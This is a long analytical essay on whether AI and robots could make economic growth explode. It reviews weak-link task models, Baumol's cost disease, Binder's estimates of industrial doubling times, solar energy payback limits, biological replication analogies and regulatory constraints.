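Depletion of copper and oil would hardly restrict industry's first doubling, but oil could run out by the second, and the remaining copper ore could be very low-grade by the third or fourth. Industry would have to prepare for the loss of oil from the start, because if it spent the first two doublings building machines that burn oil, about three-quarters of its equipment would be only a few years old when the oil ran out, and owners would have to convert or scrap much of it. The limits set by sunlight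 and waste heat are much further off.

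## Would tasks that machines cannot do hold growth back?

Industry may depend on some tasks that machines cannot do and that have no substitute. If machines could do everything in a factory except repair the pumps, the number of factories would depend on the number of people who repair pumps. Many economists expect bottlenecks of this kind to keep AI from speeding up growth very much.

Their case starts with US income per person, which has grown about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electrification, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts this history in a summary of an article by the economist Charles Jones. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because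 calculation was only one part of the job. Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### How one slow task limits the total

Task-based models treat output as the result of many tasks, each of which either workers or machines can do. If all tasks are equally important, total output is

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

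where Yᵢ is the amount done of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A task done in unlimited amounts then adds nothing to the average, while a neglected task adds a very large number, which makes Y small. Total output therefore stays finite even if machines do most tasks infinitely well. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies, and the scarcest one sets the total.

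In the March 2026 edition of their paper, Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how well one task can replace another, at 0.3. This is the average in a review of studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Other studies they cite found 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ because the studies count cases where firms move tasks from workers to machines.

They also point to computers, whose share of US business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though chips became vastly more powerful. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected with an elasticity below 1. However, if people had kept using computers for the same few tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have pushed that share almost to zero. New uses kept it up, which also shows how widely a general-purpose machine can spread.

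### If machines did 95% of the work

Suppose production consists of equally important tasks, each with the same number of workers, and σ is 0.2. Machines then take over 95% of the tasks and can do an unlimited amount of each. The share of tasks that people still do, u, is 0.05.

If the workers whose tasks disappeared add nothing elsewhere, output rises by a factor of

(1/u)^(σ/(1−σ)) = 20^0.25 ≈ 2.1

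If they all move into the remaining 5% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many workers, and output rises by a factor of

(1/u)^(1/(1−σ)) = 20^1.25 ≈ 42

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay in their old tasks | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Whether workers can move makes a 20-fold difference in every row, and much of the disagreement about weak links comes from people using different formulas. Jones and Tonetti use the first formula for their most striking examples. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so doing all of its tasks infinitely well would raise output by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they estimate is a third of GDP, would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%). Conversable Economist also reports a 19% gain, but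 for automating half of all inputs, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

Those calculations assume that the former office workers stay idle. Suppose instead that they all took manual jobs and did them as well as the people already there. With a third of income each going to cognitive labour, manual labour and capital, automating cognitive work would raise output by 48% instead of 19%. If the stock of machinery and buildings also doubled to equip them, output would be 2.4 times as large. This would still be a single jump, because people would remain essential.

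### A simulated future with weak links

The formula in which workers move comes from a growth model in Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In the model, machines take over more tasks each year, so the existing machines spread over more tasks while workers concentrate on fewer, and neither gets better at any given task. If machines take over a fraction x of people's remaining tasks each year, concentrating on fewer tasks raises workers' productivity at a rate of x/(1−σ). A constant x therefore gives constant growth, which could explain why a century and a half of automation never made growth accelerate. The model also allows explosive growth if machines eventually do everything in both production and research.

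Jones and Tonetti also let the machines improve, and they try to measure how fast automation has been. They use official productivity data from 1950 to 2023 for US private business, and separate data for agriculture, carmaking, retail, software and computer manufacturing. No statistics record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, 1.7% of the tasks that people still did passed to machines, or 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

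At σ = 0.3, a rate of 1.7% raises labour productivity by 2.4% a year, which accounts for all the growth in the corresponding measure since 1950. Jones and Tonetti infer that people hardly got better at individual tasks, while machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a looser summary of a talk they gave, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

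These results depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how farms and factories worked decades ago. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January edition, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key weak link in their results.

They then simulate a future economy that invests 20% of its output, spends some on research, and uses the resulting ideas to improve machines, which automate more production and more research. In one scenario, machines keep improving as they have in US business as a whole. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The table assumes that people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

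| | Like US business as a whole | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual outcome | steady growth of 19% a year | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If 3% of tasks always need people, the path looks the same for the first 75 years, but growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

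The eventual outcome depends on Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back into research, automation and further growth. Growth keeps accelerating if Φ is above 1, but if Φ is below 1 it settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, here 1% a year. That is 19% a year when Φ is 0.95, but only 9% when it is 0.9. The January edition used a σ of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40 for US business as a whole, so growth exploded after more than a century. The March edition used a σ of 0.3 and found no explosion. Both editions predict modest gains for the next few decades, so that part of the forecast is more robust than the rest, at least if automation continues at its historical pace. Even at that pace, the January edition found that a one-off 25% rise in research productivity would increase the gain in output after twenty years from 4% to 22%.

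### Does past automation predict what AI will do?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that nothing in this model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas firms would direct research towards whichever tasks were holding them back. Jones makes a similar point in the slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), noting that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. Those returns would attract inventors and investors to the remaining tasks.

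Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which investment can multiply while the human workforce grows slowly. This would change the forecast a great deal, but mainly by assuming that machines can do the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are already perfect substitutes within each task, and people stay employed because Jones and Tonetti assume that machines are bad at some tasks. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. Under another of his suggestions, better machines would make people more productive at the tasks they keep, so those tasks could hold growth back less than in the original model without anyone being replaced.

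In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Peter McCluskey describes a later version of the simulations, in which σ is 0.2 and the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. He expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks robots will match a typical person at general labour around 2030. Jones's slower scenario implies that this won't happen until the 2040s or later, and McCluskey attributes nearly all of their disagreement to this difference in dates.

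Jones and Tonetti's own numbers support his emphasis on dates. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, going from 81% automated to 95% would take 79 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take 32. If human-level AI and robots made the same change in ten years, and there were enough machines, the formula x/(1−σ) would give productivity growth of about 19% a year, or 13% with the elasticity σ at 0. The pace of automation therefore makes much more difference than the elasticity, which McCluskey blames for Jones's slow growth.

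His evidence for a fast pace is weaker. He correctly points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Past automation is also a poor guide to a machine that can learn any job. But he then extrapolates from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer to when such a machine will be able to do physical work, such as repairing a pump. Robots' current success rates on unfamiliar household tasks don't justify that extrapolation.

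### Can freed workers do the remaining tasks?

Binder accepts that machines might not be able to do some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. That figure is the bottom of the range in the table above, where σ is 0 and every worker can switch to the remaining work. He adds that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by the time the economy had grown that much.

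Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, or about five years at 14 months each, and longer from today's starting point. That is not much time to solve problems that no one had solved before. If the last tasks took ten years to automate, growth would stall for a while, but industry would already be 20 times its present size.

The argument also depends on many people changing jobs. If 5% of workers initially do the tasks that machines can't, the first four doublings raise that share to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Retraining one worker in 20 within 14 months seems feasible, especially with an AI system coaching each recruit, but retraining 40% of the workforce in the same time, as the fourth doubling requires, does not. If only a quarter of the freed workers could ever do the remaining tasks, output would grow less than sixfold with σ at 0.

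Who can move depends on the tasks. Industry would probably still need people for jobs like connecting cables in cramped spaces or freeing seized bolts, which take practice but not a decade of study. A commenter on a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, objects that a pilot can't retrain as a paediatrician in a day and that changing careers gets harder with age, but few of the remaining tasks would resemble paediatrics. Industry could also recruit from offices and shops as well as from its own workforce, so it could keep growing for longer than these percentages suggest.

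### Can heavy industry grow without the rest?

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline* disputes that the slowest part of the economy limits the rest. It describes the economy as a network of processes, in which a group of processes can grow by itself as long as it doesn't need inputs from those that aren't growing. For example, ten times as much steel doesn't require ten times as many lawsuits or hospital visits. The post therefore rejects the common claim, also behind the 20-fold limit, that automating a share X of the economy can raise GDP by a factor of at most 1/(1−X). That claim assumes the economy is a pipeline in which every stage has to expand together.

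The post's example is an automated core of mining and manufacturing that makes its own machines and buys only what it can't make, such as computer chips and rare earths. The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. Competition with farms for workers could have stopped factories from growing, but farm machinery freed people to leave farming.

The main objection in the comments is that the network is too densely connected to split. Nearly everything depends within a few steps on steel, concrete and copper wire, so a self-sufficient core would have to be as large as the economy of a big country. The author, who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, agrees that the core would be very large, but expects it to be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. He also accepts that the 1/(1−X) limit would hold until the automated supply chains became self-sufficient.

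Size doesn't seem a serious problem, because the United States and China already contain nearly all of such a core. It would be more serious if any loop in the core depended on work that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti list five tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades: helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Of these kinds of work, a steelworks needs only wiring and negotiation. A new plant can have wiring designed for robots, and human-level AI could presumably negotiate the contracts.

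Heavy industry has four more plausible connections to human work.

- Design is cognitive, so human-level AI could do it by definition. The post's author thought in January 2026 that language models still couldn't design anything mechanical, and he made his whole argument conditional on their learning to design and tune machinery.
- Maintenance is harder to separate. Binder's task data put maintenance, repair and installation at about 6% of the work in a self-growing economy. If people had to do all of it, in fixed proportion to output, industry could grow about 17-fold before it ran out of people, even if everyone became a mechanic.
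- Permits need officials only because the law says so. Governments could approve one factory design and allow many copies, or let AI review applications. If they refused, permits could limit growth however capable the robots were.
- Trust may also require a person, since lenders and insurers may want someone to answer for a plant's safety. One engineer can sign for a much larger plant, but the checks behind the signature become thinner unless AI does them.

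Maintenance is therefore the task most likely to hold growth back, though redesign could reduce the problem. According to the post, electric-car makers replace many flexible high-voltage cables with stamped or rigid conductors, which machines can stack and bolt together. Refrigerator makers produce insulating foam inside the cavity, so nobody has to handle floppy sheets of it. Such changes remove a task instead of automating it. A model with a fixed list of tasks can represent this only as a better way to do the same task.

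### Experiments and other delays

Research may have its own weak links. Jones writes in the working paper behind his talk that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Human-level AI could make those decisions, but as in chipmaking, it would still have to wait for results. For example, to find out whether a robot's gears will survive three years of factory work, engineers have to wear some out. They can test many gears at once and load them more heavily than normal, but they then have to assume that accelerated wear resembles normal wear.

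Binder's industry only copies existing plants, so it needs research mainly for the equipment that replaces people. Firms would have to develop and test robots for the last manual tasks before industry could grow without workers. Slow experiments could therefore delay an industrial explosion, or interrupt it when workers for those tasks became scarce. Once the robots worked, copying them would need few further experiments.

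Firms may also be slow to adopt technology that works. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Binder replies that slow adoption can only postpone an explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labour than like cars or trains, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That is good evidence about offices, where adopting AI takes a subscription, but factory owners have to replace equipment. Investors can build new automated plants without waiting for them, though, which limits how long reluctant firms could hold back overall growth.

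### Expensive care and cheap steel

Even if industry needed no people, most spending could eventually go to services that people provide. When machines make goods cheaper but a carer still looks after the same number of patients, care becomes more expensive relative to goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. Factory output then doubles five times, to 32 times its original level, while the amount of care stays the same. An hour of care then costs 1,024 times as many goods as before, and care takes 97% of spending. The model's measure of total consumption rises only 1.9-fold, and more goods alone could never quite double it. Total consumption can therefore be close to its limit while steel output is still growing explosively.

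The work that stays human may be work that people prefer a person to do. Jones suggests the arts, music and sport. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) proposes Starbucks as a test case, because its drinks are so standardised that machines could have replaced much of its staff years ago, and managers have automated more and more of the work to raise thin margins. Partial automation can also make workers more valuable. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. Jones expects drivers to fare worse, because AI could do their whole job.

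Binder's point that babysitting has no bearing on how fast factories can multiply holds only if factories need almost nobody, because carers and mechanics come from the same population. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide care, and machines then take over 95% of the factory work. If preferences stayed the same and workers could move freely between jobs, people would choose about 7 times as many goods and 1.6 times as much care. Goods output would rise far less than 20-fold because most workers would be worth more as carers. If factories needed people for only a thousandth of the work, goods output would rise about 61-fold. In either case, owners or governments that wanted factories more than care could expand industry further by outbidding patients for workers.

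## How much faster could growth become with other methods or new technology?

The estimate of a yearly doubling assumes that factories keep using the methods of 2017, which American firms chose when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. In an automated economy, those incentives would reverse, because robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage while every industry competed for machinery. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if firms adapted to these prices without inventing anything. His central estimate is a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

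### Methods that already exist

The simplest change is to eliminate spending that only supports human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and lunches. Binder removes these costs and takes 10% off the cost of factories and vehicles that no longer need toilets, locker rooms or driver's cabs. With construction lags included, growth rises from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Binder is more confident in this change than in any other, although he had to guess how much legal, accounting and consulting work exists only because firms employ people.

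AI could also run average plants to the standard of the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only a third of this gap to things AI could supply, such as good management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. He also assumes that half of the gain from AI saves labour, which would already be cheap. That leaves a saving of roughly 6% on all inputs, so growth speeds up only modestly. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Given this breakdown, that looks far too generous unless AI could run plants much better than anyone does now.

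Growth could be faster if equipment were cheaper and less durable. Suppose a factory owner can buy a machine for $100,000 that lasts 30 years, or one for $70,000 that lasts five. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $6,500 a year and the flimsy one $16,200. If money invested elsewhere doubled every year, the durable machine would cost $100,000 a year and the flimsy one $72,300, because the durable machine's extra 25 years of use would be worth little at the time of purchase. Binder estimates that redesigning equipment and buildings this way would by itself raise growth from 0.68 to just under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from lighter buildings. However, the limits on how far each item could be redesigned are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Binder says no measurements support them.

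Firms could also use more labour with each machine. In Binder's model, half of all industries then need less than half as much ordinary equipment per unit of output. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, whereas the price of labour in the model falls by 92%.

A steel mill in 1947 employed more workers and needed less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would suit an economy with cheap robots. Binder compared 97 of his 398 industries across five sets of accounts from 1947 to 2017 and used a computer to pick the cheapest method for each product. Choosing a method from 1972 also meant using that year's builders and lawyers, so the computer couldn't combine the best parts of different eras. It chose methods mostly from the oldest accounts for heavy materials and mostly from 1987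 for machinery.

The table shows the growth rates with construction lags, with plants running day and night and all output reinvested.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and staff services | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
| Without offices and staff services, older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
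| Older methods for all 97 industries, with better management and cheaper equipment too | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

The 1.12 figure has the best support among the faster results, because it compares products such as electricity by physical quantity. For machinery, Binder had to use dollar values adjusted for inflation, which can't fully capture how much machines have changed. The older accounts may also understate how much equipment industry used. Many American machines were probably old after the Depression and the war, so they would have lost much of their book value even if they still worked well. Some savings could also come from omitting pollution controls that later plants had to install. The slow end of Binder's range is therefore much better supported than the fast end.

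Consumption would slow growth, as it does with 2017 methods. If owners reinvested half of output, a doubling would take roughly 8 to 17 months instead of 4 to 8. The source of electricity matters even more. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives a maximum growth rate of 0.48 per year, or a doubling every 17 months, for an economy that has removed its offices but runs on today's solar panels. The faster rates would require fossil fuels or a better way to make electricity.

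### Why delays matter more at high speed

Improving the methods brings diminishing returns unless construction gets faster too. In the one-industry formula from earlier,

g = a × e^(−gT)

a is the growth rate without delays and T is the construction lag in years. The table compares a lag of half a year with one of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

| Growth without a lag (a) | With a half-year lag | With a five-week lag |
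|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 2.97 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 4.90 |

With a half-year lag, making capital four times as productive raises growth from 0.70 to only 1.71. More productive capital helps more than faster construction when growth is slow, but less when growth is already fast. Starting from 0.70, doubling capital productivity raises growth to 1.13, while cutting the lag to five weeks raises it to 0.91. Starting from 1.71, doubling productivity raises growth to 2.40, while cutting the lag to five weeks raises it to 2.97.

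Some production delays are hard to avoid because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and an advanced chip takes about 90 days to make. Binder assumes that AI and robots could cut most production times to a third. If they couldn't, his fastest growth estimates would fall the most.

### Cheaper machines and shorter doublings

New technology could make every machine easier to build. Binder expects this within a few doublings, because by then AI workers would vastly outnumber people and could do far more research. Davidson and Hadshar argue in their note for Forethought that the growth rate would double if robots and other machines became twice as easy to make.

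"The Industrial Explosion" lacks good data on robots, so it uses experience curves from other industries. The middle column of the table gives its figures for how many times production has to double before costs halve. The last column converts these into how much costs fall with each doubling.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
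| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, by an investment firm's estimate | 1 | 50% |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as for the whole economy, and the first doubling takes a year, the next three take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. Six doublings then take 3.6 years, instead of the six years they would take at a constant growth rate.

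If the trend continued, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into the first five years. That is impossible, but the early doublings might still follow the trend. Whether they would depends on how falling costs affect growth.

Goods can get cheaper without industry becoming faster at copying itself, as happened in the US. US output has grown about ninefold since 1947, which is more than three doublings. On the whole-economy curve, that should have roughly doubled the maximum growth rate, but by Binder's measure the rate more than halved, because engineers mostly saved labour by adding machinery. With cheap robots, engineers would try to save machinery instead, so future progress could speed up growth more, though experience curves based on past prices can't show how much more.

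Some costs may not fall at all. After adjusting for inflation, fossil fuels cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, according to Oxford researchers quoted in Volts' *Learning curves will lead to extremely cheap clean energy*. Solar power, wind power and batteries have been getting roughly 10% cheaper each year. If robots got cheaper as quickly as solar power but the price of some essential input stayed flat, as fossil fuel prices have, that input would increasingly limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation covers robots but not the factories and infrastructure that robots need.

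### Extrapolating to a planet full of robots

Davidson and Hadshar also ask whether the Earth would run out of room for robots before doublings became very short. They suppose 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powers humanoids that use 100 watts each, like a human body. That would power 10^14 robots, a billion times the 100,000 or fewer that factories had made when Davidson and Hadshar wrote.

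A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings. Over that growth, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days if costs halve every five doublings, to a few hours if they halve every three, and to about 0.03 seconds if they halve with every doubling.

The last result shows that the method breaks down. An experience curve relates cost to the amount produced, not to the time it takes to melt metal or carry a part across a factory. Yet the result of a few hours assumes that every delay shrinks about a thousandfold along with costs. If construction lags stayed at half a year, the one-industry formula would give a doubling time of about four weeks instead. The curves also come from much smaller increases in production, and nothing in the calculation makes them level off. Choosing a slower curve makes these problems less obvious without solving them.

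The estimate of the Earth's capacity is also too high, though this matters less. Robots that each used 1 kilowatt, as the earlier cost table assumes, would need ten times as much power as the estimate allows. The estimate also assumes 5% of the sunlight is available, or about 10,000 terawatts, while Binder estimates that efficient solar panels covering all the world's land would deliver about 6,000. Correcting both figures removes only four of the 30 doublings and changes "a few hours" to about a day.

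Davidson and Hadshar use these times to argue that crowding wouldn't prevent doublings in days or weeks. They don't present them as a forecast. They consider days or weeks a reasonable limit based on comparisons with animals. Physics offers a more direct way to find the limit.

### How quickly could solar power copy itself?

Today's solar power takes a year or more to produce the energy used to build it, which limits how fast an economy that runs on it can grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* looks for the shortest energy payback time that decades of engineering might achieve.

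Better chemistry would help only a little with the main metals. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that. Binder's energy savings therefore come mainly from using less material. Most of a solar panel's mass protects it for 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a lighter panel that lasts one year is enough.

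His design is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would roll out over the ground and staple down. It would carry two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well, each half a micrometre thick. Batteries that turn iron ore into iron and back into rust would supply power at night, and aluminium lines would carry power up to 1,000 kilometres. The whole system would generate as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of that building energy goes into the cables, converters and power lines, and less than a fifth into the panels.

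The factories that make the system need energy too. When an economy grows quickly, most factories are young and have made little, so each panel has to carry a larger share of the energy spent on building them. Binder's estimate of the payback time becomes

10.4 + 154g days

where g is the growth rate per day. The growth rate can't exceed the inverse of the payback time, so the fastest possible growth is about 0.054 a day. The factories add about eight days to the payback time, and energy production doubles in 13 days at best. The last column of the next table also includes the time needed to process materials and build the factories.

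| Design | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, daytime only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km of power lines, daytime only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of power lines, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

The figures for factories are not wildly optimistic. An aluminium smelting cell in Binder's design has to run for 16 days before the energy used to make its output equals the energy used to build it. The figure for today's aluminium industry is 38 days. For fabricating transmission towers, the figures are 78 days in Binder's design and 84 days in today's industry.

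The durability of the materials is less certain. The panels would have to survive a year outdoors behind very thin moisture barriers, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder developed the design with Claude's help and used it to work out how light each factory could be. Engineers haven't built any part of this system at scale. Even if the true limit were three times as long, it would still be far shorter than a year.

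These times are a limit on energy production, not a forecast for the economy. Binder writes that robots, vehicles and chips might be tighter limits because they need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing. He can't estimate their limits from basic physics in the same way.

### Bacteria, flies and rats

Living things show that fast copying is physically possible. An *E. coli* bacterium in sugary broth divides every 20 minutes. With unlimited food and space, its descendants would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 23 hours and outgrow Jupiter within two days, according to Grow by Ginkgo (2023), the magazine of a biotechnology company. This does not happen in practice because such growth requires tightly controlled conditions.

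Davidson and Hadshar consider bacteria too simple to rebuild an economy, so they look at animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They infer that machines able to respond to their surroundings might copy themselves about as quickly.

The comparison leaves out the animals' food. A rat turns grain into more rats, but it doesn't grow the grain, which takes a field and several months. It gets most of what it needs ready-made, like the machine von Neumann imagined in a sea of spare parts. An industrial base would have to produce its own inputs, including refined metals, electricity and chips. The six-week figure is therefore closer to the time a robot factory needs when its suppliers deliver everything on demand.

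Plants and algae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from light, air, water and minerals. The fastest algae double every couple of hours. But Salk Institute (2021) researchers studying *Wolffia*, the fastest-growing plant known, describe a trade-off between growth and other functions, such as putting down roots and defending against pests. Industry also has to do more than grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out that algae can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or form large, stable structures.

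A useful replicator would eventually have to make every machine in a modern economy, as well as copies of itself. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators could multiply first and then switch to building more complex machines, guided by something like instinct or by instructions from AI. This could save a lot of time if the replicators were good at both copying themselves and building other machines. But biology offers only weak evidence that they could be, since no organism that doubles in days can also build industrial machinery.

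### Are smaller machines faster?

Smaller machines can work faster because they have more surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in materials faster, and because their parts travel shorter distances. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that most industrial processes run about five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size. With round-the-clock work and shorter-lived equipment as well, he estimated that a machine shop could double in five weeks instead of about a year. Most of the tiny factories would build more tiny factories, and a few would build normal-sized goods.

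The argument works for cutting and assembly, because a tool moving at the same speed crosses a part a fifth as long in a fifth of the time. The engineer named ovens and electric motors as exceptions. Precision also gets harder, because an error of a hundredth of a millimetre matters five times as much on a part a fifth of the size. The energy needed to refine a kilogram of aluminium doesn't depend on the size of the machine it goes into, so a miniature factory that makes its own weight in parts five times as fast needs about five times as much power per kilogram of machinery.

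The same limit applies to nanotechnology, because machines built atom by atom would still need energy to break chemical bonds. Binder calculates that if they stored power overnight and moved it across a country, energy production would take weeks to double. If they used sunlight where it fell, doubling times of several days might be possible. Binder's film already takes advantage of small scale, with light-absorbing layers thinner than many bacteria. Even at the thermodynamic minimum, making a square metre of it takes about 1.2 megajoules. Supplying that in one second would require sunlight more than 1,000 times as strong as the midday sun, so solar energy could never support the shortest doubling time in Davidson and Hadshar's extrapolation.

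### How many doublings fit on the Earth?

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. If efficient solar panels covering all the world's land, including every farm, forest and city, could deliver 6,000 terawatts, energy use could grow about 330-fold, or a little over eight doublings. At four to eight months each, those doublings would take about three to six years.

Some materials would run short earlier. By 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from now, Binder's panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and engineers could probably design panels without caesium. Tin reserves would run out before 1,000 terawatts. Covering all land with panels would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, roughly as much as geologists think remains to be mined.

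Nuclear power wouldn't need the land, but it would add heat to the Earth. Spread over the planet's surface, 1,000 terawatts is about 2 watts per square metre, around half the warming effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, though dark panels on bright desert would still add some. To double more than eight times, an economy would have to produce more with each unit of energy or collect sunlight at sea or in space.

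## Would governments and owners allow it, and who would gain power?

Even if the robots worked, an automated steelworks would need an investor, a site, a grid connection and a government that allowed it. Firms might adopt the technology slowly, or rules on land, building and labour might hold them up. Governments might also limit growth deliberately. Slow adoption would probably delay growth by years, not decades. Rules and deliberate limits could last much longer, depending on how they worked.

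### Slow adoption

Newcomers could build automated plants even if existing firms were reluctant to. In Binder's simple transition model, cutting investment more than a hundredfold delays the first doubling by only about seven years. Growth would stay low for decades only if nearly all the world's investors ignored machines that quickly paid for themselves.

Some owners would have a reason to resist, just as a steelmaker with old mills loses money when new mills bring the price down. But *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* points out that when returns are high, an investor who reinvests more can overtake a cautious one within a few years. To resist, established owners would therefore have to block newcomers, for example by refusing to sell them ore, land or chips.

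AI software has met little resistance so far. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a podcast with the forecasters Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, one speaker calls its spread extraordinarily fast and sees no sign of the roadblocks people expected. This is weaker evidence about automated plants, which need land and permits.

### Rules on land, building and labour

The economist Eli Dourado argued in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023) that AI might do little for growth because rules and entrenched interests already keep better methods out of housing, health care, energy and transport. The barriers in housing and health care would hardly affect factories that make their own machines, but those in energy would matter a great deal because power stations are the slowest part of the build-out.

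Moorhouse, summarizing his interview with Binder, says that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. But the calculations include only some of the effects of regulation. The 2017 accounts include what American firms spent on complying with rules, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* removes all the time the firms spent waiting for approval.

Mandatory waiting periods alone would keep growth at today's pace only if they were extremely long. Suppose an economy would grow at 0.8 a year without delays, and a rule makes all new capital wait five years after builders have committed the materials. By the one-industry formula used earlier, growth drops to 0.24 a year, and the economy still doubles in just under three years. Holding growth to 3% would take a wait of more than a century. Firms could also apply for permits before buying materials, so the wait would slow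 growth less.

Delays matter more during the build-out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an economy that reinvests half its output takes 8.4 years to quadruple its electricity output if the construction lag averages one year, and 6.6 years if it averages half a year.

Limiting the number of new plants each year would slow growth much more than delaying them. If a government capped new plants at 5% of today's capital each year, industry would take at least 20 years to double and another 40 to double again, because growth could no longer compound. An overworked permit office could unintentionally have the same effect, since five doublings would bring roughly 32 times as many applications.

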